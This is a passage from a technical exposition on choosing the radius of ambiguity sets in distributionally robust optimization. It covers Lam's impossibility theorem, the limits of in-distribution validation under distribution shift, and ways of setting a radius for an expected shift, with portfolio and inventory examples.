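The second application is a portfolio of ten US industries, based on 50 monthly returns from April 1968 to June 1972. The investor can hold between −100% and 100% of her capital in each industry, and her reward is the exponential utility −exp(−return). In the bootstrap samples, robustness lowered the average reward at every positive δ, even with so few observations for ten assets, so the mean criterion selected δ = 0. But at δ = 3, the variance was 42% lower, and the loss in expected utility was only 0.07%.

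The utility is close to −1 for ordinary monthly returns, so losing 0.07% of it is equivalent to losing about 0.07 percentage points of return each month, or 0.8 points a year. Many investors would accept that loss for a 42% lower variance, but some would not.

On the bootstrap frontier, values of δ between 2 and 5 looked reasonable. Above 5, each further reduction in variance came with a noticeably larger loss of utility, and above 10 the loss clearly outweighed the reduction.

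The usual confidence sets lay far beyond this range. Gotoh and colleagues calculated which δ gives the same portfolio as a Kullback-Leibler ball with a stated probability of containing the source distribution:

| Confidence level | Equivalent δ |
|---|---|
| 90% | 55 |
| 95% | 58 |
| 99% | 63 |

Lowering the confidence level from 99% to 90% barely reduces the radius, because most of it is needed to cover errors in 49 free probabilities at once. The chi-squared radius with one degree of freedom would be about 17 times smaller at 95%. Since δ grows roughly with the square root of the radius, this would correspond to a δ of around 14, though the relation is accurate only for small δ. The estimate suggests that even a radius calibrated for the certificate alone would be larger than the frontier indicates.

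Gotoh and colleagues then evaluated the portfolios on three later periods of about 50 months each, from July 1972 to March 1985. In all three, a larger δ gave a lower mean utility and a lower variance. The portfolios from the confidence sets had a low variance but lost substantial utility. All the portfolios came from a single training period, and the market may have changed since then, so the tests support the general pattern better than any particular δ.

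### Lam's impossibility theorem

The expansion does not show whether another form of robustness, or a different rule for shrinking the radius, could do better. Lam proved that in large samples and smooth problems, neither can improve on the sample average approximation, even for a decision-maker who cares about more than the average.

The theorem concerns a decision's excess cost under the source distribution. This is a random quantity, because the decision depends on the dataset. Let A and B be the excess costs of two methods. A is at least as good as B in the sense of second-order stochastic dominance if

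$$\mathbb{E}[u(A)] \le \mathbb{E}[u(B)]$$

for every convex function u that never decreases. A convex u penalises large excess costs more than proportionally, so everyone who dislikes both cost and risk prefers A, however strong the dislike. An equivalent definition is that B has the same distribution as A plus an amount that is never negative, plus noise that averages zero whatever the rest of the sum is.

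The theorem covers methods with a tuning parameter λ, where λ = 0 gives the sample average approximation. λ can be the weight of a regularisation penalty or the radius of a 1-Wasserstein ball, if the cost is convex in ξ and ξ is unbounded. For a divergence ball, λ is the square root of the radius. The main conditions are:

- The n observations are independent, and the number of decision variables stays fixed as n grows.
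- The expected cost is smooth, and its gradient is zero at the best decision x\*. (Lam extends the result to an optimum on the boundary of the feasible set, if the same constraints bind for the data-driven decision as for x\*.)
- The decision responds smoothly to the data and to λ, so that it is approximately x\* + Y/√n + λK. Here Y is normal with mean zero, and K is the direction in which robustness moves the decision.
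- Moving away from x\* in the direction K raises the expected cost.
- λ tends to zero as n grows.

The argument is easiest to follow with a single decision variable. Near x\*, the excess cost is half the curvature H of the expected cost times the squared error of the decision:

$$\tfrac{H}{2}\Big(\tfrac{Y}{\sqrt n}+\lambda K\Big)^2 = \tfrac{H}{2}\,\tfrac{Y^2}{n} + \tfrac{H}{2}\,\lambda^2K^2 + \tfrac{H\lambda K\,Y}{\sqrt n}.$$

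The term in Y² is the excess cost of the sample average approximation. The term in λ² is always positive. The last term is noise that averages to zero for any given value of Y², because Y is equally likely to be positive or negative. Robustness therefore adds a positive amount and noise to the excess cost, which makes the robust solution worse than the sample average approximation under second-order dominance.

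How much worse the robust decision performs depends on how fast λ shrinks as n grows. If λ shrinks faster than n^(−1/2), the added terms become negligible, and the two methods perform alike. If it shrinks more slowly, the λ² term dominates, and the excess cost falls more slowly than 1/n. If λ is proportional to n^(−1/2), all three terms shrink at the same rate, and the robust decision remains worse by a non-negligible fraction of the excess cost.

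Suppose the manager forecasts the spot price, and her cost is half the squared error. A penalty on high forecasts makes her subtract λ from the sample average. If the price has a standard deviation of 1 and she has 100 observations, her average excess cost is 0.005 without the penalty. It rises by 1% with λ = 0.01 and doubles with λ = 0.1, which is 1/√n. Even at λ = 0.1, the penalty improves her forecast in the 31% of datasets where the sample average is too high by more than 0.05, but she can't tell in advance whether hers is one of them.

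The profile method sets a radius of order n^(−1/2), so in this setting it gives a confidence region but a slightly worse decision. In their review, Blanchet and colleagues acknowledge that a radius of this order gives the robust estimate a bias of order n^(−1/2) and leaves its large-sample variance unchanged, so its mean squared error rises. They call this a valid criticism if only mean squared error matters, but they argue that other criteria count too, such as fairness and how the error depends on model complexity.

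Ridge regression, which penalises the squared coefficients, has a lower mean squared error than ordinary regression if the penalty weight is suitable, even in large samples. Lam explains that this does not contradict the theorem because the improvement is of a smaller order than the theorem considers. The best weight is of order 1/n and reduces the average excess cost, which is of order 1/n, by an amount of order 1/n². The penalty also adds noise of order n^(−3/2). Ignoring constants, at n = 1,000 the reduction is a thousandth of the excess cost and about a thirtieth of the added noise.

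The table compares the resulting rates in a smooth problem with d above 2. A radius for the lowest average cost shrinks fastest.

| Purpose of the radius | 1-Wasserstein ball | Divergence ball |
|---|---|---|
| Containing the source distribution | n^(−1/d) | 1/n, if ξ takes finitely many values |
| A valid certificate | n^(−1/2) | 1/n, with a smaller constant |
| Lowest average cost | 1/n, or zero | 1/n², or zero |

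At n = 3,000, the rate 1/n is about 55 times smaller than n^(−1/2), again without constants.

### Why selected radii look larger

In the experiments, however, both the validated and the oracle radii shrank roughly as n^(−1/2), not 1/n. This may be partly because a radius chosen separately for each dataset varies with random variation in the data and can't be negative.

In the price forecast, for example, the best fixed λ is zero at every sample size. But an oracle who knew the true mean would set λ equal to the error whenever the sample average was too high, and to zero otherwise. If the price has a standard deviation of 1, the oracle's λ would average 0.4/√n.

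Holdout validation responds to even more noise. With 80% of the data used for training, it sets λ to the amount by which the training average exceeds the validation average, or to zero if the difference is negative. This λ averages 1.0/√n, although any fixed λ above zero would raise the expected cost. Five-fold cross-validation gives the same λ on average if the manager averages the best λ from each fold. If she pools the held-out costs before choosing, the errors from the five folds cancel exactly, and she selects λ = 0.

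A selected radius of order n^(−1/2) therefore doesn't prove that a radius that large lowers the average cost. In the ten-asset portfolio, though, a moderate fixed radius did lower the average cost, so chance can't be the whole explanation there.

### Where robustness can still lower the average cost

The theorem describes what happens when n is large relative to the number of decision variables. The portfolio result is consistent with it because the investor has only 30 observations for ten assets. Lam notes that in some inventory problems, other methods provably beat the sample average approximation at every sample size.

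High-dimensional problems are another exception. If a regression has 500 coefficients and 1,000 observations, the theorem doesn't apply, because it assumes the number of coefficients stays fixed as n grows. When only a few of many predictors matter, penalising the absolute values of the coefficients can help a great deal, and using some Wasserstein balls is equivalent to adding such a penalty.

Smoothness also matters, because in some problems with kinks the excess cost of the sample average approximation shrinks only as n^(−1/2). Duchi and Namkoong showed that a divergence ball can improve this rate to 1/n in certain examples. Someone who solves many similar problems at once can also do better by pulling each solution towards a pooled one.

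These exceptions fit the experiments, in which robust decisions had their clearest advantage when data were scarce. None of the exceptions involves a changed distribution. The theorem concerns cost under the source distribution, so a positive radius could still lower the cost under a different target distribution.

### What a mean-cost criterion gives up

Choosing the radius to minimise average cost can make the certificate unreliable, as it did in the portfolio simulations even with the oracle radius. It also ignores the variance, which a little robustness affects most. In the industry portfolio, using the mean criterion gained 0.07% of expected utility but missed a 42% reduction in variance.

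Lam doubts that this reduction should count. If the decision-maker dislikes risk, she should build that into the cost function, as the investor's exponential utility already does. Besides, a decision's average cost over many uses varies much less than its cost in a single use, although an investor who makes one large bet gets no such averaging. If the factory manager buys electricity on 250 independent days, the variance of her average daily cost is 1/250 of the variance for one day.

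Gotoh and colleagues value a low variance for another reason. If a decision's rewards are widely spread, a small error in the estimated probabilities can greatly change its expected reward. For a small divergence ball, the gap between the average and the worst case is proportional to the standard deviation. Reducing the variance by 42% therefore reduces both the standard deviation and this gap by 24%. The investor could then report an equally reliable certificate with a margin about 24% smaller. This benefit doesn't depend on the investor's attitude to risk or on the distribution changing.

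Differences in the mean are also hard to detect near its optimum, because the mean is nearly flat there. Suppose the monthly utilities of the portfolios at δ = 0 and δ = 3 typically differ by 1%. With 50 months of data, the standard error of the average difference is 0.14%, twice the difference that an investor who chooses δ by the mean alone has to detect. For normally distributed returns, the standard error of an estimated variance is about 20% of its value with the same data, so a 42% reduction in variance is easier to detect.

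## What in-distribution validation cannot detect

All the reasons given so far for choosing a small radius assume that the decision-maker will act under the distribution that generated her data. If the distribution changes first, a radius tuned on source data may be far too small, and nothing in her validation scores will warn her. The argument has four premises:

1. A validation score estimates a decision's expected cost under the source distribution.
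2. Two situations can have the same source distribution but different target distributions.
3. A rule that uses only source data can't tell these situations apart, so it selects the same radius in both.
4. The best radius for one target is not the best for the other.

It follows that no such rule can select a good radius in both situations.

Researchers who work on distribution shift largely accept this limitation. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) point out that an estimate from held-out source data is no longer valid after a shift. In *Robust Generalization despite Distribution Shift via Minimum Discriminating Information*, Sutter, Krause and Kuhn (2021) call it "hopeless" in general to learn from training data under an arbitrary, unknown shift.

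Li and colleagues show where the missing information enters. They prove that, with high probability, the excess cost of the robust decision under the target T is at most

$$L\cdot\min_{Q\in B_\varepsilon(S)} W(Q,T)\;+\;\Big(\max_{Q\in B_\varepsilon(S)}\mathbb{E}_Q[h(x_S,\xi)]-\mathbb{E}_S[h(x_S,\xi)]\Big)\;+\;\text{terms without }\varepsilon.$$

The ball is centred on the source S, x_S is the best decision for the source, and L bounds the steepness of every decision. The term in large brackets is the extra loss due to robustness, which grows with ε and can be estimated from source data. The term with L depends on the distance from the ball to the target T, which shrinks as ε grows and reaches zero once the ball contains T. Nobody can estimate that distance from source data alone.

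### An investment whose average return may fall

An investor knows the returns of n = 400 past projects and must decide how much money, x ≥ 0, to put into the next one. If the return is ξ, her loss is

$$-x\xi+\frac{\gamma x^2}{2}.$$

The quadratic term is a cost that rises with the size of the investment, such as more expensive borrowing.

An adversary with a transport budget of ε can lower the mean return by exactly ε. (*Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) uses the same fact to bound how far the average outcome in an outside dataset may have drifted.) The worst-case loss is therefore the loss at a mean return of ξ̄ − ε, where ξ̄ is the sample mean, and the robust investment is

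$$x=\frac{\bar\xi-\varepsilon}{\gamma},$$

or zero if this is negative. In this problem, the radius is simply a deduction from the sample mean.

Suppose the mean return is μ under the source and μ − Δ under the target. The best investment under the target is (μ − Δ)/γ, and any other amount x has an excess loss of (γx − μ + Δ)²/(2γ). Averaging over datasets gives, for a fixed ε,

$$\frac{1}{2\gamma}\Big[(\varepsilon-\Delta)^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\Big],$$

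where σ is the standard deviation of the source returns. The formula ignores the datasets in which the investment would be negative, which are extremely rare at the small radii below.

Let the source mean be 10% and σ be 20%, so the standard error of the sample mean is 1 percentage point. If x is in millions of dollars and γ = 0.05, the investor invests about $2 million without robustness. Her expected excess loss is $1,000 times the expression in square brackets, with returns in percentage points. The table gives this loss in thousands of dollars.

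| Radius | No shift | Mean return falls by 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 3 points | 10 | 1 |

The 400 past returns have the same distribution in both columns, so they can't tell the investor which column she is in.

A cleverer rule would not solve this, because no investment can suit both a mean of 10% and a mean of 7%. Whatever she chooses, the squared errors for the two means add up to at least 3²/2 = 4.5. Any method that uses only source data, with or without an ambiguity set, therefore gives her an expected excess loss of at least $2,250 in at least one of the two situations, even with unlimited data. A radius of 1.5 points puts her halfway between the two means and costs her $3,250 in either situation.

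### The radius that validation selects

Suppose the investor uses five-fold cross-validation. For each fold, let t be the average return in the training data and m the average in the held-out data. Apart from a term that doesn't depend on ε, her average held-out loss is

$$\frac{(t-\varepsilon-m)^2}{2\gamma}.$$

If she pools the folds, the best ε is the average of the five differences t − m. With folds of equal size, t and m both average to the overall sample mean, so the differences average to 0 and she selects a radius of exactly 0 for every dataset.

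If she instead averages the best radius from each fold, the result is positive, because each fold's best radius is t − m when that is positive and 0 otherwise. The difference t − m has a standard deviation of 2.5σ/√n, and its positive part averages about σ/√n, or one point. A fixed radius of one point has an expected excess loss of $2,000 without the shift and $5,000 with it, which is half of what she would lose under the shift with no robustness.

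This protection is accidental, since neither calculation uses Δ. She would select the same radius if the mean return were about to fall by 6 points, or to rise. With 40,000 past projects, the average would be only 0.1 points.

Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, face the same problem with a different ambiguity set, in which some share of future observations may come from an arbitrary distribution. They acknowledge that training data alone can't identify this share, so they treat it as a "robustness budget", which they still tune by validation.

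### Guarantee-based radii under the same shift

A radius from a theorem might seem safer because it is usually larger. The investor's certificate is valid if the true mean return is at least ξ̄ − ε. For normally distributed returns with a known σ, this happens with 95% probability when

$$\varepsilon=\frac{1.645\,\sigma}{\sqrt n}.$$

At n = 400 the radius is 1.6 points, and her expected excess loss under the 3-point fall is about $2,800, compared with $10,000 with the pooled validated radius.

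But this formula doesn't contain Δ either. If the investor collects a hundred times more data, or 40,000 returns, her radius drops to 0.16 points and her expected excess loss rises to $8,100. She loses nearly all the extra protection because it came from having little data.

The classical radius, which makes the ball contain the whole source distribution, also shrinks in proportion to 1/√n but is much larger. If returns lie between −100% and 100%, the calculation used earlier for the spot price gives a radius of about 729/√n points. The table shows the expected excess loss under the 3-point fall, in thousands of dollars.

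| n | Pooled validation | 95% bound on the mean | Classical radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 10 | 2.8 | 49 |
| 40,000 | 9.0 | 8.1 | 0.4 |
| 4,000,000 | 9.0 | 8.9 | 6.9 |

With 400 returns, the classical radius is 36 points, so the investor puts in nothing and forgoes the $49,000 that the best investment would earn. With 40,000 returns, the radius is 3.6 points, which happens to be close to the shift. With 4 million, it is 0.36 points and gives little protection against it.

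The certificate fails along with the decision. The 95% certificate is valid under the source distribution in 95% of datasets, but under the shifted mean it is valid in about 9% at n = 400 and practically none at n = 40,000. Lambros and Melo (2025) report a similar result in *Welfare at Risk*, from simulations of bounds on a policy's harm. Bounds calculated for one population with a radius of zero almost never held in a shifted population, at any sample size.

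Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn keep the radius constant as n grows. At the value of 0.01 from the earlier example, this amounts to deducting 0.14 standard deviations, or 2.8 points, from the mean return. That deduction would nearly cover a 3-point fall, but the investor would use the same radius if she faced a 6-point fall.

However the investor chose the radius, her certificate limits the expected cost under every distribution within ε of her data. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* makes the corresponding point about prediction thresholds. For a fixed radius, coverage holds for every distribution in the ball, but a radius chosen by a rule of thumb gives no high-probability guarantee even for the source. To apply her certificate to the target, the investor needs some reason to think the target lies in the ball.

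### Whether anything else could identify the target

The investor may know more than her past returns. Garg and colleagues prove that even someone who knows the source distribution exactly, and the distribution of inputs in the target, cannot determine a classifier's accuracy in the target unless assumptions about the shift determine how outcomes there depend on inputs.

A simplified version of their example shows why. In the source population, half the patients are ill, and a test is positive for 80% of the ill and 20% of the healthy, so half of all tests are positive. In the target population, 68% are positive. Two different changes could produce these same test results. If the illness has become more common and the test works as before, 80% of patients are now ill. If a positive result still means an 80% chance of illness and a negative one a 20% chance, 61% are ill. A clinic that treats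 everyone treats 20% of patients unnecessarily in the first case and 39% in the second.

Even the past data can be interpreted in two ways. Suppose option A costs nothing 99% of the time and 100 otherwise, while option B always costs 5. The average of the worst 10% of costs is 10 for A and 5 for B. On this measure, B is better by 5 if the rare large costs are real, but A is better by 5 if they are recording errors that will not occur in use. *DORO* (2021), a paper on robust optimization with outliers, uses a similar construction to prove a limit on what any learner can achieve.

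Assumptions about the shift can make up for missing target data. *Beyond Discrepancy* (Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri, 2024) assumes a particular link between source and target and works out when source data are sufficient for accurate classification in the target. Many models work well after a considerable shift, which motivated the paper. The impossibility therefore applies to unrestricted shifts. But source data alone can't confirm that such a link will hold. For the investor, the simplest such assumption is that the mean return will not change, which makes Δ = 0 and removes the problem.

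Outside information can also narrow the range of targets. Sutter and colleagues give the example of a manufacturer who learns that a recession has begun and expects demand to fall by at least a certain percentage. The sales records don't contain this information, so a rule based only on those records can't use it.

### Data that contain earlier shifts

A more practical objection is that real datasets often cover several regions, hospitals or years, and the differences between these may show how large a future shift could be.

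Suppose the investor's 400 projects come from five regions, 80 from each, with average returns of 6%, 9%, 10%, 12% and 13%. A random split puts projects from every region into each fold, so her validation scores don't reflect how hard it is to move to a new region. She could instead hold out one region at a time. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (2025) recommends this kind of validation because the target is unavailable during training.

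She has to change the selection criterion as well as hold out regions. If she pools the five scores, she still selects a radius of exactly 0, because the differences between training and held-out averages cancel as they did with random folds. If she uses only the worst region's score, she selects 5 points, the gap between the 6% region and the 11% average of the others. This raises her profit in the worst region from $11,000 to $36,000 and lowers her average profit across the five regions from about $97,000 to $72,000. Whether 5 points is a sensible radius depends on whether the next region will resemble the worst one so far.

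When the data have no suitable groups, researchers sometimes create an artificial shift. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) orders the examples within each known group by similarity, holds out the top and bottom fifths in turn, and picks the radius with the highest accuracy for minority groups. The paper presents this as an alternative to the heuristic or arbitrary choices common in practice. But the size of the artificial shift depends on the cutoff, and a real shift may be larger or of a different kind.

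A similar question arises when the validation and test data come from different periods. *Robustness in Sequential Decision Making under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026), a study of traders who continuously quote prices for shares, tuned robustness on one period and tested it on another. For Apple shares in 2020, the test period had many more trades, wider price spreads and higher volatility than the validation period. Tuning worked best when the two periods were broadly alike, though it remained fairly reliable when only some features changed. This is encouraging for markets that keep changing in familiar ways, but less reassuring about a sudden break. A radius that adapts over time doesn't solve that problem because, as *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* notes, it expands only after someone has observed the change.

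If nobody knows which groups matter, there may be no selection criterion provably better than average accuracy. According to *DORO*, an earlier theorem implies that for any method of selecting a classifier without group information, there are groups for which that method does no better than choosing the classifier with the highest average accuracy. But average accuracy is not a safe criterion. *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig, 2021) reports a case in which using it to decide when to stop training gave a robust accuracy of zero.

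### Shifts for which a larger radius does not help

The argument also assumes that the best radius changes with the target, but some shifts leave it unchanged. *Deciding When to Decide* (2026) points out that if only the spread of outcomes changes and the decision-maker cares only about the mean, the old decision remains optimal. Suppose the investor's returns are normally distributed, and their standard deviation doubles to 40% while the mean stays at 10%. The target is then 16 points from the source in Wasserstein distance, but the best fixed radius is still 0. If she set ε to 16 points to cover the shift, she would almost certainly invest nothing.

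In other problems, a moderate increase in the radius does not change the decision. Li and colleagues describe one in which ξ always equals 1 in the source distribution, the decision x lies between 0 and 1, and the cost is |1 − xξ|. The robust decision is x = 1 for every radius below 1, the same as without robustness, so the increase gives no protection against any shift.

A favourable shift makes robustness costly. The table shows the investor's expected profit in thousands of dollars, including the effect of sampling error.

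| Change in mean return | ε = 0 | ε = 3 points | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises by 3 points | 159 | 132 | 169 |
| None | 99 | 90 | 100 |
| Falls by 3 points | 39 | 48 | 49 |

If the mean rises by 3 points, the excess loss is $37,000 at ε = 3, compared with $10,000 at ε = 0. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* likens robustness to an insurance premium. Here the premium for choosing ε = 3 over ε = 0 is $9,000 if nothing changes and $27,000 if the mean rises. If the mean falls, choosing ε = 3 reduces the loss by $9,000.

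Whether the investor should choose the larger radius depends on her goal and on how likely a fall is. If a rise and a fall are equally likely, ε = 0 gives the higher average profit. It also gives the smaller maximum excess loss, $10,000 instead of $37,000. The larger radius is better if she wants to maximize the lowest of the three profits, or if she has reason to expect a fall. Validation on source data can't determine how likely a fall is or which goal she should choose.

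The argument does not apply to people who want only regularization. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, note that a divergence radius that shrinks in proportion to 1/n acts as a penalty on the variance of the loss. People who expect no shift and use the radius this way can tune it by validation, because the score then measures the loss they care about. A tuned radius close to zero may well be correct, given Lam's theorem for smooth problems with a large sample relative to the number of decision variables. Duchi and Namkoong, however, want protection that doesn't vanish as data accumulate, and they regard the lack of guidance on choosing the ambiguity set as the most important limitation of their approach.

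### Why "smaller radii perform better" can be circular

In the experiments described earlier, small radii often gave a lower cost on new data from the same source as the tuning data. This is good evidence about out-of-sample cost, but it does not show whether small radii are robust to a shift, because the test measures what the tuning minimised, which is cost on data from that source.

Suppose the investor obtains 100,000 further returns from the source and estimates her expected excess loss at $1,000 for ε = 0 and $10,000 for ε = 3. These figures are not evidence against using the larger radius to protect against a fall in the mean return, because she would have obtained the same ones whether the mean was about to stay the same, fall by 3 points or fall by 6. A larger test set would only make her estimates of expected excess loss under the source distribution more precise.

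Comparisons with an oracle have the same limitation. *Distributional Portfolio Optimization (DPO)* (2026) compared a validated radius with one from a Bayesian credible set, which contains the unknown distribution with a chosen probability given the data and prior assumptions. It simulated returns from a single model and measured how much each portfolio's tail risk exceeded that of the oracle-radius portfolio. The Bayesian radius came closer to the oracle and didn't require setting aside 24 months of data for validation. This is an advantage if future returns follow the same model. But the oracle radius is best only for that model, so after a harmful shift the rule that tracks it more closely could do worse.

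*Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* avoids part of the confusion by reporting separately how well a method approximates the source distribution, how reliable its ambiguity set is, and how good the resulting decisions are. It also warns that a smaller radius is not evidence of greater reliability. Experiments on a single source also don't show that small radii fail under a shift, because testing that requires data from a different distribution.

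## Choosing a radius for an expected shift

The investor can't learn from past returns how far the mean return will move before she invests again. To choose a radius that protects against that move, she needs other information, such as a forecast, a record of earlier changes or an expert's judgement.

### The cost of a decision after a shift

Li and colleagues show what this information has to supply. Only two terms of their bound, described earlier, depend on ε. In full, the excess cost of the robust decision under the target T is, with high probability, at most

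$$L\cdot\min_{Q\in B_\varepsilon(S)} W(Q,T)\;+\;\text{penalty}(\varepsilon)\;+\;(J_S-J_T)\;+\;\text{sampling error}.$$

The penalty is the worst-case cost of x_S minus its expected cost, where x_S is the best decision for the source. J_S and J_T are the lowest achievable expected costs under the source and the target. The sampling error shrinks as n^(−1/2) in any dimension if the cost, its steepness and ξ are all bounded.

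The robust decision's cost under the target exceeds its worst-case cost over the ball by at most L times the target's distance from the ball. Apart from sampling error, that worst-case cost is no higher than that of x_S, because the robust decision minimises the worst-case cost. The worst-case cost of x_S is J_S plus the penalty, and subtracting J_T proves the bound.

Suppose the investor has unlimited data and can invest at most $3 million, and every return falls by 3 points. The table gives each term in thousands of dollars.

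| | ε = 0 | ε = 3 points | ε = 6 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift term | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty | 0 | 60 | 120 |
| J_S − J_T | −51 | −51 | −51 |
| Bound | 39 | 9 | 69 |
| Actual excess loss | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The bound is lowest at the best radius, but it is loose. It is much higher at a radius of 6 points than at 0, although the investor loses the same amount at both. If she could invest at most $2 million, L would be smaller and the bound would be 9 at both ε = 0 and ε = 3, so she could no longer use it to choose between them.

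### When the size or the direction is known

Li and colleagues set ε equal to the Wasserstein distance between source and target when the decision-maker knows it. A smaller radius leaves the target outside the ball around the source, and a larger one increases the penalty without reducing the shift term. But the distance measures only the size of a shift, not its direction. An investor who knows only that the mean will move by 3 points would use ε = 3, and if the mean rose, she would lose more than with ε = 0.

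If the decision maker knows the direction of the shift but not its size, she can guess a target distribution in that direction and set ε to its distance from the source distribution. The ball still extends in every other direction, so the adversary can choose shifts that she knows won't happen. If she knows both the direction and the size, she hardly needs a ball for the shift. For example, a factory manager who expects a tax of 3 can add 3 to each past price.

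Li and colleagues tested these rules on a shop that orders two products. Average demand is 50 units for each, and the shop has room for 105 units. An unsold unit costs 1, while a missing unit costs 3 for the first product and 5 for the second. As in Scarf's problem, an unrestricted 1-Wasserstein ball would not affect the orders, so the adversary may move only the mean of a normal distribution.

In the first test, the shop knew the size of the shift, but its direction varied at random over 500 runs. The robust shop ordered more of the second product, whose shortages cost more. This hurt when demand rose mainly for the first product, but it helped more when demand rose for the second. The advantage over the non-robust order grew with the size of the shift.

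In the second test, the shop knew the direction of the shift and guessed its size, with guesses ranging from a third of the true size to four times it. When demand was about to rise mainly for the first product, a small guess kept the robust order close to the non-robust one, and larger guesses made the robust order increasingly worse. The shop knew which product would need more stock but used this knowledge only to set the radius, and a larger radius moved stock towards the other product.

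A larger application covers ten stores, each with an average demand of 20 units. Stock ordered in advance costs 5, 10 or 20 per unit, depending on the version, and emergency orders cost 30. The stores can ship stock to one another. Demand then rises in a known direction, by at most about 6% in total. When the planner underestimated the rise, robust plans generally cost less than the non-robust plan, which ordered too little in advance.

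Overestimating the shift was expensive when advance stock was cheap. At a price of 5, the robust planner soon ordered so much that it spent almost nothing on emergency orders and shipping, and nearly all further stock was wasted. Its plan then cost substantially more than the non-robust one. This problem diminished at higher prices because the cost of advance stock limited how much the planner ordered.

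### A ball that contains the target but leaves the decision unchanged

Even a correct radius may not help. In the one-point example of Li and colleagues, where the cost is |1 − xξ| and ξ equals 1 under the source, the worst-case cost is

$$(1-x)+\varepsilon x.$$

So the decision stays at x = 1 for every radius ε below 1. When ε > 1, the worst-case cost is lowest at x = 0, and when ε = 1, it is the same for every x.

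Suppose ξ rises to 1.5. A ball of radius 0.5 contains this target, so the certificate of 0.5 is valid, and the decision x = 1 has a loss of 0.5. The decision x = 2/3 would have zero loss, but it isn't the unique solution of the robust problem at any radius. A radius above 1 leads to x = 0, which is worse because its loss is 1 for every value of ξ.

### Distances between past environments

A decision-maker with data on many past shifts can use them to set the radius. Suppose the factory manager has 20 years of spot prices. She calculates the Wasserstein distance between each year's prices and the previous year's, which gives 19 distances. If the next distance is exchangeable with these, meaning that every ordering of all 20 distances is equally likely, it exceeds the largest of the 19 with probability at most 1/20. The largest past distance is then a radius with 95% coverage.

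With T past distances, the rule selects the one with rank

$$\lceil (T+1)(1-\beta)\rceil$$

in increasing order. If this rank is greater than T, no finite radius has the required guarantee. Five past changes support only 83% coverage, however many observations each year contains.

*Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* ranks the errors of its predicted radii in the same way. The guarantee still holds if the analyst can only estimate the past distances, as long as the estimates are no smaller than the true values.

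Estimated distances are often too large, because two samples from the same distribution still differ. The average returns in the investor's five regions (6%, 9%, 10%, 12% and 13%) have a variance of 7.5. With 80 projects per region and a standard deviation of 20% across projects, chance alone would produce a variance of 5. Two-thirds of the observed variance may therefore be noise, and a radius based on it would be safe but more conservative than necessary.

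The more serious objection is that the next shift may not resemble the past ones, and ranking past distances cannot protect a manager against the first shift of a new kind. In simulated portfolio tasks with a target coverage of 95%, one version of the learned radius had an estimated coverage of 94.7% when the new tasks resembled the old. Coverage fell to 76.2% when the predictors took higher values than before, and to 19.4% when the prediction model was deliberately wrong. In a separate sequence of 1,500 observations with an abrupt change, a fixed rule covered only 59%. An adaptive rule covered 95% overall but needed 123 observations after the change to recover.

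If some sites differ from hers more than others do, she can give each site its own radius, as *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* does for historical datasets.

### Validating on another site or a later period

The investor can measure how much past shifts would have cost her instead of how far the distributions moved. She runs cross-validation with whole sites or periods as the folds and fixes the selection criterion in advance. If the folds are periods, she trains only on those before the held-out period. Differences between sites that don't affect the cost of a decision would increase a Wasserstein distance, but they don't influence a radius chosen this way.

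The number of regions now limits the accuracy of the radius. The investor's 5-point radius, taken from her worst region, has a standard error of about 2.5 points, mostly because that region has only 80 projects. The radius is also likely too large, because she picked the region with the lowest average, and part of its poor result is probably bad luck. With more projects in the same five regions, she could estimate each average more accurately, but she still wouldn't know what a sixth region is like.

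When the data are split by time period, the gap between training and validation should match the intended use. If the investor will keep her portfolio for three years, she learns little about the shift she faces by testing it on the month after the training period.

*Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* includes a chronological test on monthly portfolio decisions from December 2007 to December 2025. One rule with a safety margin was designed to cover the next block of returns 95% of the time. Its estimated coverage, which is noisy, was 94% for 49 US industries and 95% for ten exchange-traded funds. This suggests that recent changes can be a useful guide in markets, even through two crises. A separate check of the certificates was less encouraging for the industries, with a success rate of 92%.

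### Estimating a plausible shift from the data

Many datasets have no labelled sites or periods. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, look for groups within the data that could become more common in future. They work with prediction sets rather than decisions. For an image classifier, a prediction set is a list of labels that should contain the true one with, say, 95% probability. They want this to hold throughout a divergence ball, and they estimate the radius on validation data:

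1. Choose the smallest share of the data that a future population might resemble, such as a third.
2. Draw random directions in the space of inputs. Along each one, consider the slabs between two parallel planes that contain at least this share of the data, and find the slab where the prediction sets fail most often.
3. Enlarge the prediction sets until, for 95% of the directions, they reach the required coverage even in the worst slab.
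4. Calculate the divergence radius that corresponds to sets of this size.

A faster procedure regresses the prediction errors on the inputs in half of the validation data to find the direction in which the errors grow. It then uses the other half to ensure coverage along that direction. To prove that this finds the worst shift, Cauchois and colleagues have to assume that the same direction is worst for prediction sets of every size.

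They tested both procedures on new versions of well-known image datasets, which other researchers had collected by following the original instructions. Standard prediction sets contained the true label for 88% of the new CIFAR-10 images, against a target of 95%, and for 80% of the new ImageNet images, against a target of 90%. The robust sets had higher coverage with every method of estimating the radius and were not much larger.

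This is consistent with the argument that source data can't reveal the target, because the procedures would have selected the same radius if the new images had been far harder. The procedures help when the future population resembles a group already in the data, and the user has to decide how small that group may be. If the investor applied the idea to her projects, she might learn that small firms earn less, but not that all returns are about to fall by 3 points. Cauchois and colleagues describe their way of estimating the shift as heuristic.

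### Using expert knowledge about what may change

A single distance can't distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones. For the investor, a doubled standard deviation was a much larger shift than a 3-point fall in the mean, but only the fall changed her best investment.

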